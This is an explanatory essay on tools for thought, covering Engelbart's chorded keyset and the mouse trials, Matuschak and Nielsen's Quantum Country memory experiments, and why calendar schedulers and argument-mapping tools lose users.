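The keyset's five keys can be pressed in 31 combinations, or chords. Engelbart's group assigned 26 of them to the alphabet by counting in binary, so the thumb alone produced A, the index finger B, both together C, and the middle finger D. Engelbart said his six-year-old children learned the code in less than a week, and he thought a few hours' practice was enough to make the keyset useful. SRI tried to use it to test whether a computer could speed up the learning of physical skills, but everybody learned it so quickly that the computer's help made no visible difference.

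*NLS/Augment* disagrees, calling the keyset a high threshold for the average user, with invisible modes that were hard to remember. Both accounts may be right. The letters were easy, but capitals, digits and punctuation required extra codes or combinations with the mouse buttons, and users had to know the commands. The chapter quotes the historian Thierry Bardini, who says some visitors reported that members of the laboratory had a "weird" sign language, because they signalled chords to each other across the room with their fingers.

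Even so, a few hours is little time for someone who will spend years at a computer. Two other differences from the mouse probably mattered at least as much. One is that people already had a way to type. Engelbart conceded that the keyset was slower than an ordinary keyboard for continuous text, so every user needed a keyboard as well. The keyset's advantage was that people could use it with one hand and without looking away from the screen. It reduced movement between devices but did a job the keyboard already did, whereas the mouse did something the keyboard did badly.

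The other reason is that the keyset needed the right software. It was valuable in NLS because one or two letters made a complete command. Engelbart estimated that pointing at something on the screen took the user as much effort as three to six keyset strokes, so his group had rejected "light buttons", on-screen items that a user selects to give a command. Personal computers later relied heavily on such items, as menus and icons. The mouse therefore became popular partly because people used it in a way its inventor considered wasteful, and once they were giving commands that way, they had little use for the keyset.

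### What the pointing tests measured

The mouse had experimental support from the start. In 1964 and 1965 Engelbart's group tested it against a light pen, a joystick, a tablet-like device called a Grafacon and a homemade knee control. A computer ran the trials and recorded how quickly and accurately people selected items on the screen. The group also timed the hand's move from the pointing device back to the keyboard, and counted the time lost correcting mistakes.

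*Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (English, Engelbart and Berman, 1967) concluded that the choice of device did not depend on inherent differences in speed and accuracy. The group thought it mattered more what else the hand had to do, and how easily it could reach the device and take control of it. The mouse stayed where the user left it, for example, whereas a light pen had to be picked up and put down repeatedly. Accounts of the result usually say that the mouse won, and Engelbart recalled that it won in every category. The mouse took an average of 1.93 seconds to select a single character and 1.68 seconds to select a word. The group left the rival devices connected for some months, and removed them when it was clear that everyone preferred the mouse.

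Eleven years later, a group at Xerox PARC that included English ran a more careful test. In *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, Card, English and Burr (1978) pointed out that the earlier study had not examined the distance to the target or indicated how much its results varied. They recruited five students who had never used any of the devices, and dropped one who was far slower than the rest. Each student practised selecting highlighted words with each device for four to six hours, until they had nearly stopped improving.

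The students' improvement roughly followed a simple curve:

T(N) = T(1) × N^(−a)

Here T(N) is the average time to move the cursor and select the target in the Nth block of twenty trials, and a larger value of a means that practice helps more. The mouse and the joystick were almost equally fast at first, with T(1) at 2.20 and 2.19 seconds, but a was 0.13 for the mouse and 0.08 for the joystick, which sensed pressure and hardly moved. By the sixtieth block, the curves give about 1.3 seconds for the mouse and 1.6 for the joystick.

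Practice could even reverse which device was faster. In some trials the students used "step keys", which moved the cursor one character or line at a time, and in others they used "text keys", which could also jump by a word or paragraph. The text keys were slower at first, at 3.86 seconds against 3.03, because the user had to plan a route, but they were faster by the end. The fitted curves cross after roughly 400 trials, or about two hours of work, so a half-hour comparison would have shown the step keys to be faster.

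Card and colleagues also concluded that the mouse left little room for improvement. Moving the cursor took longer when the target was farther away or smaller, and the time increased at almost the same rate as when people point with a finger or stylus. Even an ideal device would be only about 5 per cent faster for a distant, one-character target. So after a few hours of practice, the students were pointing almost as fast as the hand allows.

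Neither experiment tested what people can do after a year, which was the question that mattered most to Engelbart. Neither compared skilled users of the mouse and keyset with skilled users of the mouse and keyboard, and nobody in the Xerox test had to compose or revise anything. With long practice, people might also have become better at using some of the rejected devices. In a 1984 message reproduced in *Doug Engelbart Discusses Mouse Alternatives*, Engelbart recalled that a foot-operated mouse was workable but made his leg cramp. He assumed that such problems could be overcome, but his laboratory had too much else to do to find out.

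### Tricycles and bicycles

Engelbart thought designers worried too much about making systems easy to learn. He pointed out that a tricycle is easy to learn and natural to use, but most people think a bicycle is worth the few hours it takes to learn to balance. In 1973 he compared computers to cars, which nobody expects to master without training. He expected serious "knowledge workers" to learn special languages for working with computers, with effort comparable to years of special training.

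The argument is sound for people who use a tool constantly, as Engelbart assumed they would. If the keyset takes five hours to learn and then saves two seconds on each correction, someone who makes 200 corrections a day gets the time back in 45 working days. Someone who makes ten a day needs 900, or more than three years, and may have changed jobs by then.

The analogy also leaves out some reasons a child can expect learning to ride a bicycle to be worth the effort. The child has watched other people ride and knows how useful the skill is. Bicycles are also much alike, so the child won't have to learn a new one in six months. A new user of NLS had seen few skilled users, was learning a system that kept changing, and could use most of the skill nowhere else. The observers remarked that people who had once resisted a system would not give it up. This suggests that people came to value it once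 they had learned it, though they may just have been reluctant to start learning again.

Engelbart's position still has defenders. List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End* favors a return to learnable tools for expert users, though "maybe not the chorded keyboard".

### Money, personal computers and ease of use

Barnes says that AUGMENT's business declined because the system ran on large computers while personal computers spread in the 1980s. That is plausible, and it could also explain which parts of NLS survived. Someone with an unconnected personal computer could use a mouse and edit text, but could not share a screen or a Journal with colleagues. The spread of personal computers cannot explain, however, why the research lost its support between 1974 and 1977, before they were common in offices.

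Funding and management explain those years much better. The laboratory depended on a few government sponsors and was part of an institute organised for smaller projects, so it was vulnerable when the sponsors' priorities changed. But sponsors had supported the work for about fourteen years, and Tymshare kept improving the software after buying it. Lack of money explains why Engelbart could not continue his programme, but not why so few customers wanted the product that already existed. Engelbart didn't claim to understand the collapse. He thought that everyone involved, from his own staff to the sponsors and clients, had different ideas of what such systems were for, and he eventually decided that "it isn't the market's fault" when customers aren't ready for what someone is trying to sell.

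The market may have favored systems that were easy to use on the first day over systems that were more powerful after a year, but the evidence is limited. Xerox gives some support for this explanation. Its researchers had both fast keystroke commands and the easier method of pointing at things and moving them, and pointing spread. They were skilled people who used computers heavily, so they were not simply afraid of learning. But they were designing for office workers who had never used a computer, and a company with such customers may have to sell the easier product whatever its own experts prefer. The explanation also depends on NLS having given its users much more power after a year, which nobody had measured.

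### What one case can support

Comparing the mouse with the keyset suggests that people can adopt one part of a system without the rest if that part is useful on its own, works with other companies' software and does something their existing tools do badly. The mouse met all three conditions, and the keyset met none of them very well. The Journal had a similar weakness, since it was valuable only when a whole group kept its records there. Designers who want people to adopt a complete way of working should therefore expect them to take the convenient parts and leave the rest. They should also ask whether those parts would still serve the original purpose, since a mouse can help someone choose from a menu without helping them understand their problem any better.

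The Xerox experiment also suggests that a short trial can rank tools wrongly. Two hours of practice reversed the ranking of two sets of cursor keys. An adequate trial of a tool meant to change how people reason might well take months, and few companies or customers would wait that long.

Plenty of people learn to type, program or play the violin, so the fate of NLS doesn't show that people won't learn difficult tools. The effort of learning NLS, the change in sponsors' priorities and the arrival of personal computers all affected the system within about fifteen years, which makes it hard to tell how much each mattered. Much of the evidence also comes from Engelbart, his former colleagues and an institute that promotes his work, while customers who tried AUGMENT and gave it up left far fewer records. Some of those customers may have judged correctly that it wasn't worth the trouble.

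## What did Nielsen and Matuschak build, and what did they learn?

Matuschak and Nielsen built Quantum Country, a website about quantum computing that recorded its users' answers over months of use. Nielsen dates it to March 2019, half a century after NLS. It was a much smaller tool than NLS, but nobody had measured what NLS did for its users after a year of practice. Matuschak had helped build the iPhone's operating system at Apple and had led research and development at Khan Academy, which makes online lessons. Nielsen had done research in quantum computing.

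That October, Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) used the site as the test case for an essay. They were disappointed that computers had changed human thought so much less than writing had, and they wanted to know how people could invent tools with effects as large as writing's. In a reply also titled *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, Mark Bernstein, who develops hypertext software, called this the wrong standard and said that not even Engelbart had claimed it. He suggested aiming for tools as transformative as bookkeeping or library shelving.

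### How the mnemonic medium works

Quantum Country is an online textbook with review questions built into the text. Its first essay takes about four hours to read and contains 112 short questions, a few at a time. The reader thinks of an answer, looks at the correct one and marks herself right or wrong. A few days later she gets an email inviting her to answer the questions again. Matuschak and Nielsen call this combination of explanation and scheduled review a mnemonic medium.

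A correct answer during the reading postpones the question for five days. Further correct answers postpone it for two weeks, a month, two months and then four months. A wrong answer returns it to the previous interval. The schedule relies on a well-established finding in psychology that people forget something more slowly each time they successfully recall it.

Matuschak (2024) says in *How Might We Learn?* that readers take about six seconds per question, so a full round of 112 questions takes about 11 minutes. If a reader never forgets an answer, the wait between rounds at least doubles each time. She would review on days 5, 19, 49, 109 and 229, spending less than an hour in the first year. Reviewing every five days instead would take 73 rounds and nearly 14 hours.

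Quantum computing suited the experiment because it has so much unfamiliar notation. Nielsen's quantum mechanics students often thought they were stuck on a deep issue, but he found they were having trouble with basic terms and symbols. Matuschak and Nielsen compare such a student to someone who tries to write a sonnet in French with a 200-word vocabulary and blames the choice of theme for the difficulty.

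Programs such as SuperMemo and Anki already used growing intervals, mostly for vocabulary and simple facts, and a few expert users had learned to write questions that captured more abstract ideas. Nielsen and Matuschak wrote the questions in Quantum Country themselves, so readers don't need that skill. Nielsen had argued that people should write their own questions, because writing a question is part of understanding the answer. He and Matuschak worried about breaking this rule, but early readers seemed content, perhaps because the expert's questions were better than any they would have written.

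Good questions are surprisingly hard to write. Each should test one small thing and connect to other things the reader is learning, and the early ones should be almost trivial. People who tell Matuschak and Nielsen that memory systems don't work for them have often written poor questions or tried to memorise something they didn't care about.

### The first results

Matuschak and Nielsen measured "demonstrated retention", the longest gap after which a reader has recalled an answer. Someone who answers correctly after five days and again two weeks later has demonstrated two weeks of retention for that question.

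After six rounds, most readers had a total of around 6,000 days of retention across the 112 questions, or about 54 days per question. After one round, the average had been just over two days, since the site used shorter intervals at first. Reaching the sixth round took about 95 minutes of review, adding about 40 per cent to the time spent reading the essay. Matuschak and Nielsen concluded that readers got "exponential returns for increased effort", whereas most efforts bring diminishing returns.

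Six months after the launch, 195 people had demonstrated a month's retention on at least 80 per cent of the questions. That is impressive persistence with a difficult subject, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many others started and gave up.

The essay also describes a small trial in which the site held back eight questions from 25 users for at least two weeks after their first reading, while 16 others reviewed them as usual. Accuracy rose from 89 to 96 per cent in the group that reviewed the questions and fell from 91 to 87 per cent in the other group. Nobody in the reviewing group got worse, compared with 40 per cent of the other group.

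The fall from 91 to 87 is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence of forgetting. The final gap between 96 and 87 is stronger evidence that review helped, but Matuschak and Nielsen calculated the margins as if every answer were independent, and eight answers from the same person are not independent. The trial may also have understated the benefit of review, because the delayed group kept practising the other 104 questions, some of which covered related ideas.

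### Why the schedule exaggerated the curve

A reader might be able to remember an answer for three months just from reading the essay. Quantum Country would still test her after five days and credit her with remembering for five days, then two weeks, then a month. Her graph would rise steeply even if practice had done nothing for her, because the schedule limits her score to the longest interval tested so far.

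Matuschak and Nielsen raised this possibility in 2019, when they wondered what would happen if the first interval were two months. Matuschak later decided it was a serious flaw. In *Plots of demonstrated retention exaggerate exponential benefit of practice*, he wrote that he feared the graphs were misleading, because readers seemed to forget most answers quite slowly and many could probably have waited much longer before the first review. In *Log*, his working notes from 2022, he described the apparent exponential as "forced" by the system. He would rather plot how many days a reader can wait and still have a 90 per cent chance of remembering. He suspects this curve is exponential too, but he isn't sure.

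The measure also rewards luck, because it keeps a reader's best result. Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of recalling an answer after a month. If she gets three tries at that interval, she has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once and getting credit for a month. Matuschak worried about this too, though he was somewhat reassured that readers' past scores reliably predicted how they did later. He calls demonstrated retention "a scrappy metric", which seems fair.

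Another problem is that readers chose whether to continue. Someone who reaches the sixth round has returned to a website about quantum computing for months, and probably differs from the average visitor in motivation, background and memory. Matuschak accepts in *What is the causal impact of the mnemonic medium's review sessions* that the data from ordinary use show only a correlation, so he had to withhold review from some people to find out what it adds.

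### Withholding nine questions

In January 2020 Matuschak designed a larger trial to correct the faults of the first. *2020-01 Quantum Country efficacy experiment* describes a plan to split new users into three groups. One would use the site as normal. The other two would read the same text without one set of nine questions, which would then appear in their reviews after five days for one group and after a month for the other. Removing a whole set would reduce the overlap with other questions, and a month would give people more time to forget.

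After a month, most people in the normal group had a perfect score and almost none had forgotten more than two answers. Most of those who had never seen the questions missed at least three, and about a third missed five or more, as Matuschak reports in *Without review, most Quantum Country readers forget at least a third*. The comparison probably favours review somewhat, because Matuschak's plan excluded anyone in the normal group who had reviewed the nine questions fewer than twice. This removed some of the less diligent readers from that group only.

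Oddly, the two groups that had the nine questions withheld showed no drop in accuracy over time. The median reader answered five correctly after five days and six after a month. In *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal*, Matuschak concluded that the trial had not measured any forgetting. He had allowed for the obvious effects of people dropping out, and thought that practice on the remaining questions might have helped readers answer these nine.

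Another explanation is that many readers never learned the answers. Nobody tested these groups immediately after they read the passage, so the trial doesn't show how much they forgot in five days and how much they never took in. Matuschak observes in *People often struggle to remember details of prose text* that readers often didn't process or understand the details they later can't recall. If that happened here, part of the benefit comes from having to stop and answer a question, and has little to do with growing intervals between reviews.

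Matuschak's 2024 talk gives better evidence that timing matters too. Among people who had no practice on the nine questions, most missed the hardest three a month after reading, about 30 per cent missed the middle three, and about 15 per cent missed the easiest three. Others answered the questions while reading and, the next day, repeated any they had missed. They did noticeably better, but many still missed some. With one more round a week after reading, which took less than a minute, at least 90 per cent of readers got each question right at the end of the month.

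The weakest quarter of readers gained a lot from the additional round, according to Matuschak. Without practice, most of them forgot two thirds of the answers. But his working notes show that when he looked at the two hardest questions in February 2022, under what seems to be the same pattern of practice, he had results from only four of these readers for one question and five for the other. Even in their third, fourth and fifth rounds, they recalled those answers only 66 to 78 per cent of the time, and Matuschak concluded that their results would not eventually catch up.

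### Recall and understanding

The trials support the modest conclusion that a few minutes of well-timed questions help people remember the answers to those questions. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, Matuschak considers his evidence strong that people who complete the reviews remember the material, moderate that this takes little time, and only "emerging" that they would remember much less without them. He says he has no evidence yet that the effect extends to many subjects.

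Early attempts to use the format elsewhere had mixed results. Matuschak found in *It’s particularly difficult to write consistently-remembered prompts for non-technical mnemonic texts* that readers of several non-technical essays answered far less accurately than readers of Quantum Country. More than 70 per cent of readers got the worst questions in those essays wrong, compared with about half for the worst in Quantum Country. A microeconomics course came closer to Quantum Country's results. Perhaps the format works best where a question has one exact answer, which would seriously limit its use for politics or history.

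It is also unclear what people can do with the answers. Matuschak and Nielsen make a reasonable case that memory matters more than most people think. They cite 1970s research by Herbert Simon and others, which found that chess masters recognise 25,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces and reason about these instead of single pieces. Someone who has to look up every third symbol in a proof will struggle to follow the argument. One Quantum Country reader expected to get lost ten minutes into a technical seminar but followed it for 40 or 45.

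But a chess master acquires those patterns over years of playing and analysing games. A person who memorised them from cards might not know which one mattered in a given position. Matuschak has noticed something similar in his own practice, which takes about ten minutes a day and covers thousands of questions. After a question has come up several times, he may recognise its wording and answer without thinking. When he has a real problem to solve, he doesn't always see which piece of knowledge applies. The questions also stay the same for years and often feel unconnected to what he is trying to do.

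Matuschak says in *Recall rates are a misleading proxy for more meaningful goals* that the aim is to help people do things they find deeply meaningful, and that nobody yet knows whether better recall achieves this. He says he repeatedly fell into the trap of measuring recall partly because it was easy, having failed to find a good way to measure depth of understanding or emotional connection. A more useful trial might give people an unfamiliar paper or problem a few months after they read the essay, and compare those who had reviewed with those who hadn't. Without such a trial, Quantum Country is good evidence about memory but very limited evidence about augmentation in Engelbart's sense, which requires people to understand and solve more.

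### Tools made for serious work

Matuschak and Nielsen argue, drawing on Quantum Country and older tools, that good tools for thought arise mostly as a by-product of original work on serious problems. They say the inventors are usually the people doing that work or their close colleagues. They contrast this serious use with toys and demonstrations. Someone who builds a tool for mathematics without doing mathematics can easily leave out the most important part and never notice.

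Their example is Logo, a programming language that Seymour Papert helped create so that children could explore mathematical ideas, including some from differential geometry. As far as Matuschak and Nielsen know, no professional geometer uses it for research. Nielsen, who had worked in a closely related field, did not see how learning Logo would help much with differential geometry itself. They prefer an interactive essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig about how trade affects the distribution of wealth. Norvig wrote the code to answer questions he was curious about, and readers can change a line or two to test their own objections.

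The Logo example is weaker than it looks because, even if Logo is a poor tool for geometers, children could still gain something from it that a professional would take for granted. Nielsen's doubts are worth taking seriously, but they are an expert's impression, and he didn't test any children.

The spreadsheet is a better test, because almost everybody agrees that it succeeded. Dan Bricklin invented the computerised version while at Harvard Business School, and Matuschak's *Apps and programming* (2026) cites it as an invention that required deep knowledge of a field. The example supports the idea that an inventor should be close to people with real calculations to do. It gives much less support to the demand for original work, since the spreadsheet isn't known for a discovery in finance. Inventors may only need to be familiar with a common and tedious task.

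Quantum Country only partly meets Nielsen and Matuschak's own standard. Nielsen wanted to know whether aliens would have computers and, if so, what kind, and writing the essay helped him understand that question better. But he and Matuschak admit that their main purpose was to create the medium. Most of their readers seem to have had no urgent problem that required quantum computing, which may be why it was so hard to say what they gained apart from better recall.

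Builders also can't learn everything about a tool by using it for their own serious work. Engelbart's group used NLS every day, but they could not learn from this whether the system would suit other people.

### Insight through making

Matuschak and Nielsen also think the best tools contain new discoveries about their subject. They imagine a designer in ancient Rome whose client, a tax collector, wants a better way to tabulate taxes. The designer could interview mathematicians and watch clerks at work, and would probably come up with tidier Roman numerals. Inventing Hindu-Arabic numerals would take a mathematical insight as well as design skill, because the designer would have to realise that the same symbol could mean different amounts in different positions. The 2 in 72 is worth two and the 2 in 27 is worth twenty, but people can add either to a 3 in the same column by using 2 + 3 = 5.

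They describe a process they call "insight through making", in which a discovery suggests a better system and using that system leads to further discoveries. *Tools for thought* gives the history of SuperMemo as an example (Matuschak, 2021). SuperMemo's inventor, Piotr Wozniak, began with nineteenth-century research on forgetting. His experience with the program led him to develop his own theories of memory, which he used to improve it.

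Matuschak writes in *Insight through making* that this is rare because it requires expertise in both the subject and building systems. Academics tend to build toy systems that nobody could use for real work, while designers and engineers often don't understand the theory behind what they build. In *Tech industry culture rarely produces transformative tools for thought*, he adds that deep research needs a slower pace than technology companies usually allow.

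The spreadsheet also fits this claim poorly. Its central invention was the formula cell, which holds an instruction such as "add the three cells above" and otherwise behaves like any other cell. Bricklin combined ideas from programming with the bookkeepers' paper grid, which was a brilliant way to represent a calculation but didn't depend on learning anything new about arithmetic or accounts. A tool can apparently be transformative by making old knowledge much easier to use. Bernstein's comparison with bookkeeping seems sensible here, and suggests that inventors don't always need to be leading researchers in the field they serve.

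In 2019 Matuschak and Nielsen admitted that Quantum Country was not producing nearly deep enough ideas about memory. It later produced at least one surprise, which was that readers' recall hardly declined between five days and a month. This finding changed how Matuschak interpreted his own graphs and seems to have turned his attention towards comprehension. He summed up a later letter to supporters by writing, "Memory failures are often not the root problem". The process worked here in a small way, although he mainly learned about the limits of his tool.

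### Emotion

In *Taking emotion seriously*, Matuschak complains that work on tools for thought has been stuck in "Spock-space", named after the unemotional *Star Trek* character. He and Nielsen want inventors to study feelings as carefully as film directors and game designers do. They admire Grant Sanderson's videos, which make difficult mathematics seem beautiful and within reach. One, which sketches a proof in geometry, had more than 1.2 million views. But Sanderson told them he doubted that more than a small fraction of viewers came away with much detailed understanding.

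Matuschak and Nielsen proposed a "mnemonic video" to combine the attractions of film with the detail of Quantum Country. A narrator would explain why a question mattered and ask it as part of the story, and the viewer would answer in the video player. In 2019 they had only a sketch and a plan, which gave no evidence that the two would combine well, and frequent questions might ruin a good film.

The spreadsheet became indispensable without inspiring much awe, but its users see the benefit at once, when they change a number and the total updates. The benefits of reviewing quantum notation take weeks or months to appear, and Matuschak and Nielsen compare the mnemonic medium to meditation in this respect. Emotion probably matters most for tools like this, where people need a reason to continue before they see results. Some of the feelings that help may be undramatic. One reader said she found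 Quantum Country relaxing because she no longer had to worry about whether she would remember what she read.

### Why companies invest too little

Matuschak and Nielsen argue that companies invent fewer tools for thought than society would want because many of these tools are close to being public goods, which benefit many people who don't pay for them. Inventing a new kind of interface is expensive, but other companies can copy it cheaply, so the inventor pays the whole cost of the invention and gets only part of the benefit.

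Adobe spent heavily to develop Illustrator and other programs for designers. Its competitors Sketch and Figma then copied many of the best features and took some of its customers, without paying for comparable research. Adobe protects itself mainly by persuading schools and whole design departments to commit to its products, so a new idea matters less to its profits. Patents don't help much. A rival can copy the core of an idea and vary the details, and vague patents let other people sue the real innovators.

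Video games face the same problem, but many companies still invest in new interfaces because most games earn their money in the first few months, before copies can do much damage. Some very simple games are exceptions. The makers of *Threes* worked on it for more than a year, but clones started to appear within days, and a near-copy called *2048* became far more successful. Tools for thought can't easily follow the games industry, since people need years to master a serious tool and can't move on to a new one every few months.

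The public-goods problem could keep a company from funding the next Illustrator, but it didn't stop the spreadsheet. Somebody invented the formula cell and brought it to market even though it was easy to copy, and every later spreadsheet has one. One person can have an idea like that without a large laboratory, so there was less investment to protect. Copying also gave the public better and cheaper spreadsheets. The problem should be worst for tools that need years of research before anyone knows whether they work, such as NLS. Matuschak and Nielsen concede that the label "public good" is only approximate, because copying costs something and the copiers add improvements of their own.

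Bernstein doubted the focus on big companies because, in his experience, meaningful work happened elsewhere, "though of course I'd say that". He listed nine other researchers whose work the essay seemed to overlook, including the hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson. If universities and tiny firms do much of the inventing, Adobe's incentives explain less of why there isn't more of it.

Matuschak has since come partly around to this view. In a talk at MIT in March 2026, he noted that academic conferences and hobbyist meetings are full of people who don't care about the market, and that their inventions are often underwhelming too. He now blames a shortage of people who combine imaginative design, knowledge of a field and fluent programming. Programmers can make a working product without the other two skills, but designers who can't program have to persuade someone to help before they can find out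 whether an idea is any good. AI systems that write code are starting to remove that obstacle. During 2025, two designers who worked with Matuschak went from making one-off sketches to testing and refining new interfaces for several weeks at a time.

Cheaper programming should weaken the public-goods problem for early experiments, because whoever runs them loses less if a rival copies the result. But it also makes copying cheaper, so a company that has spent years on research could end up in a worse position than Adobe.

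### A design discipline, and a leave of absence

In 2021 Matuschak considered whether work on tools for thought should become a science, a branch of design, an art or a craft. He felt drawn to all four, but thought the field would progress most like design. Scientists try to find out how things are, and their results can help inventors, as research on forgetting helped Wozniak. Designers mostly accumulate useful parts and patterns, such as menus, copy and paste, or the formula cell, and find new ways to combine them. Matuschak doubted that this could become a formal procedure, and expected it to keep depending on ingenuity and luck.

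If he is right, a successful trial of one tool gives only limited guidance about the next. Quantum Country's results might help someone choose intervals for another memory system, but they are little help in designing a tool for following an argument. Tools also still need to be well made, and Matuschak thinks it absurd that researchers run elaborate studies of interfaces so poor that few people would use them voluntarily. By January 2024 he had begun to question his own habit of looking for methods that scale. *In praise of the particular, and other lessons from 2023* (Matuschak, 2024) warns that wanting to invent something for many people doesn't mean that surveys, usage data and randomised trials are the best way to invent it.

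Useful features accumulate only if other people can reuse them. In his 2026 talk, Matuschak included Quantum Country among several research prototypes for reading, with others that colour-code citations or link a paper to its author's lecture. Each exists in a separate program, so readers usually can't use two of the features together. He calls this "research purgatory", and demonstrated a reading program in which independently written features could work on the same page.

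Matuschak has paid for his research with small contributions from supporters since 2019. This means he doesn't need to sell a product, but the work depends heavily on him. According to the biography on his *Tools for thought* page, he has been on "para-academic leave" since late 2025 and is helping to make Pico, "a conservatory for human attention". The MIT talk shows that he is still interested in the subject, but the field is so small that, while he is on leave, there may be nobody else to run the missing trial of what readers can do with what they remember.

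## Why do tools that ask users to organise their thinking lose users?

Matuschak and Nielsen wrote Quantum Country's questions themselves, so readers only had to answer them. Many other tools for thought require users to supply the structure, by keeping a calendar up to date, labelling the parts of an argument or linking notes. People have often tried such tools, liked them and then stopped using them. The best-known explanation comes from a study of ordinary office software.

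### The meeting scheduler

In the 1980s some office systems offered to schedule meetings automatically. A manager entered a list of people, and the software checked everyone's electronic calendar, found a time when they were all free and told them about the meeting. The idea was simple and the programming was fairly cheap. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, explained why it was unlikely to work. ("CSCW" stands for computer-supported cooperative work, or software for groups.)

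Managers had electronic calendars mainly because their secretaries maintained them. Few of their subordinates kept one, so the meeting scheduler treated all their hours as free and booked meetings on top of their real commitments. To prevent this, they would have had to record every appointment in a calendar they didn't otherwise need, mostly for the manager's convenience. The scheduler didn't work much better for meetings between managers, because the time their calendars showed as free often wasn't. One unauthorised booking could make a manager reject the whole system.

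Grudin called this a disparity between the people who do the work and the people who benefit. He saw it in several other products. For example, a spoken comment on a document is quick to record, but the listener can't skim it and has to type in any changes. Email was an exception because most people both send and receive it, so they share the work and the benefit about equally.

A group can lose a useful tool when the people who put work into it aren't the ones who benefit. Suppose ten people each spend five minutes a week updating their calendars for a shared scheduler, which saves their manager two hours. The group gains 70 minutes a week, but ten of its eleven members are worse off. If several of them stop, the scheduler becomes unreliable and the manager loses the benefit.

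Forcing people to take part can go badly. Grudin describes a project-management system that responded to an employee's report of a serious problem by automatically requesting progress reports for the chief executive. Employees then stopped reporting serious problems. When the software alerted an administrator that employees had stopped using it, they wrote programs that periodically opened their files and changed the dates. The company eventually withdrew the system.

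Grudin thought companies kept making this mistake because the people who approve new software are managers, who can easily imagine using a meeting scheduler but are less likely to imagine maintaining a calendar for someone else's benefit. Testing didn't reveal the mistake, because an hour in a laboratory may show how someone uses a spreadsheet but not how an office will behave after several weeks. He recommended reducing the extra work as far as possible and giving everyone who does it some direct benefit. He also thought people might accept the work if someone showed them that the whole group gained, as programmers had come to accept documenting their code as part of the job.

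Shared calendars are now common in offices, which is consistent with Grudin's explanation. Once people keep an electronic calendar for their own use, sharing it takes little extra work. The disparity between who did the work and who benefited depended on office habits in 1988, so it could change without any improvement in the scheduler.

### Questions, positions and arguments

Grudin wrote his paper at MCC, a research consortium in Texas where Jeff Conklin developed gIBIS, a program for mapping discussions on a computer screen. gIBIS used IBIS (Issue-Based Information System), a notation that the design theorist Horst Rittel had proposed around 1970 for problems that people can't agree how to define.

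An IBIS map contains questions, positions that answer them, and arguments for or against each position. A bank's lending team might start with the question "How long should this loan run?" and add two positions, five years and seven years. An argument for seven years is that the monthly repayments would be lower, and an argument against it is that the applicant would pay more interest in total. If someone doubts that the applicant can afford either loan, the team can add "Can the applicant afford this?" as a new question with its own positions and arguments.

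The map works much like the linked arguments in Engelbart's story. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) quote Engelbart on better "concept structures" and trace their work to him. They recall that researchers in the 1980s expected software designers to map their own discussions during meetings, so that whoever had to change the program years later could look up why the team had chosen one design over another. Lawyers and policymakers might eventually do the same.

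Many of the early users soon reported that dividing their ideas into separate boxes, each with a name and a type, interrupted their thinking, and that the resulting maps were hard to change. A survey in 1994 found comparatively weak evidence that such tools were usable or useful, considering how much effort had gone into building them. There were a few successes, including an industrial trial of gIBIS that encouraged Conklin to help launch a commercial version, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. QuestMap failed commercially, but a few organisations used it seriously for a long time. Cognexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems* mentions one case of continuous use that had reached nine years. Although that account comes from Conklin's own institute, novelty would not explain use that lasted so long.

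*Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) explains that mapping is hard because it requires four mental tasks at once. One of the researchers had found this in a study of software designers learning a similar notation. Suppose someone at the bank says, "Seven years is safer, but not if rates go up." The person making the map has to separate the ideas in this remark and decide whether each is a question, a position or an argument. They then have to give each idea a short name and connect it to the right part of the map, by which time the conversation has probably moved on.

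The designers in this study worked on paper, so slow computers or badly designed menus can't have caused their difficulties. Better software might make a box easier to draw or move, but someone would still have to decide what belonged in it.

A practitioner's blog, Eight to Late (2011), describes the usual result. People who attended mapped meetings said the maps kept the discussion on the main issues and led to better decisions. Some learned the notation, which doesn't take long, and tried it in their own meetings, but most of them gave up after one or two. A colleague said it was "just too hard to build a coherent map on the fly" while following the discussion.

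Grudin's disparity makes the problem worse, because the people who would use the map in five years are usually not the people in the meeting. Buckingham Shum and colleagues cite Grudin on this point and argue that nobody can be expected to record their reasoning carefully just for a stranger who might need it someday. They conclude that a map has to help the people making it while they are still in the meeting.

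Conklin's former customers Albert Selvin and Maarten Sierhuis addressed this problem with Compendium, an approach in which one trained person does the mapping. This facilitator projects the map on a screen, adds to it as people talk, and checks the wording with them. The participants hardly need to learn anything. They can see at once that the group has recorded their objection, which may also stop them from repeating it. In a NASA exercise, geologists at a desert site that stood in for Mars used Compendium to discuss photographs of rocks with colleagues elsewhere.

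A facilitator removes most of the extra work from the participants, but somebody has to train and pay the facilitator. That may be worthwhile for a difficult planning meeting but is much harder to justify for a routine one. The approach also depends on individual skill. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2006) concede in *From gIBIS to MEMETIC* that "'cool tools' alone" are not enough, and that people who don't persist until they are fluent will inevitably find the software intrusive. Engelbart said much the same about learning to ride a bicycle. But someone who attends two mapped meetings a year may never become fluent, so it would be sensible for them to stop using the software.

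### Structure that people don't have yet

Argument maps are one case of a wider problem. Shipman and Marshall (1999), in *Formality Considered Harmful*, concluded from their experience with many kinds of interactive system that a number of unexpected difficulties had the same cause. The systems required people to state structure, content or procedures explicitly, which people were unwilling or unable to do. They either refused to use the formal features or worked around them.

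Users who don't organise their thoughts may be unable to do so yet, rather than lazy. At the start of a discussion about a loan, someone may feel uneasy about the application without knowing why. IBIS requires them to record that unease as a question, a position or an argument. If they record it as an argument against the seven-year loan, the group may spend twenty minutes discussing the loan's length when the real problem is an odd-looking payslip. Researchers call this early categorising "premature structure". It wastes time and can lead people to think about the wrong thing.

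Shipman and Marshall suggested letting people begin informally and add structure gradually. Software could help by proposing a structure or recognising one the user has not declared. If someone keeps putting the same three notes side by side, for example, the program might offer to group them. The research lab Ink & Switch still follows this advice. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* cites the paper and says many of the lab's prototypes let users structure things "after the fact", since a system that requires structure too early may force them to enter "bogus information".

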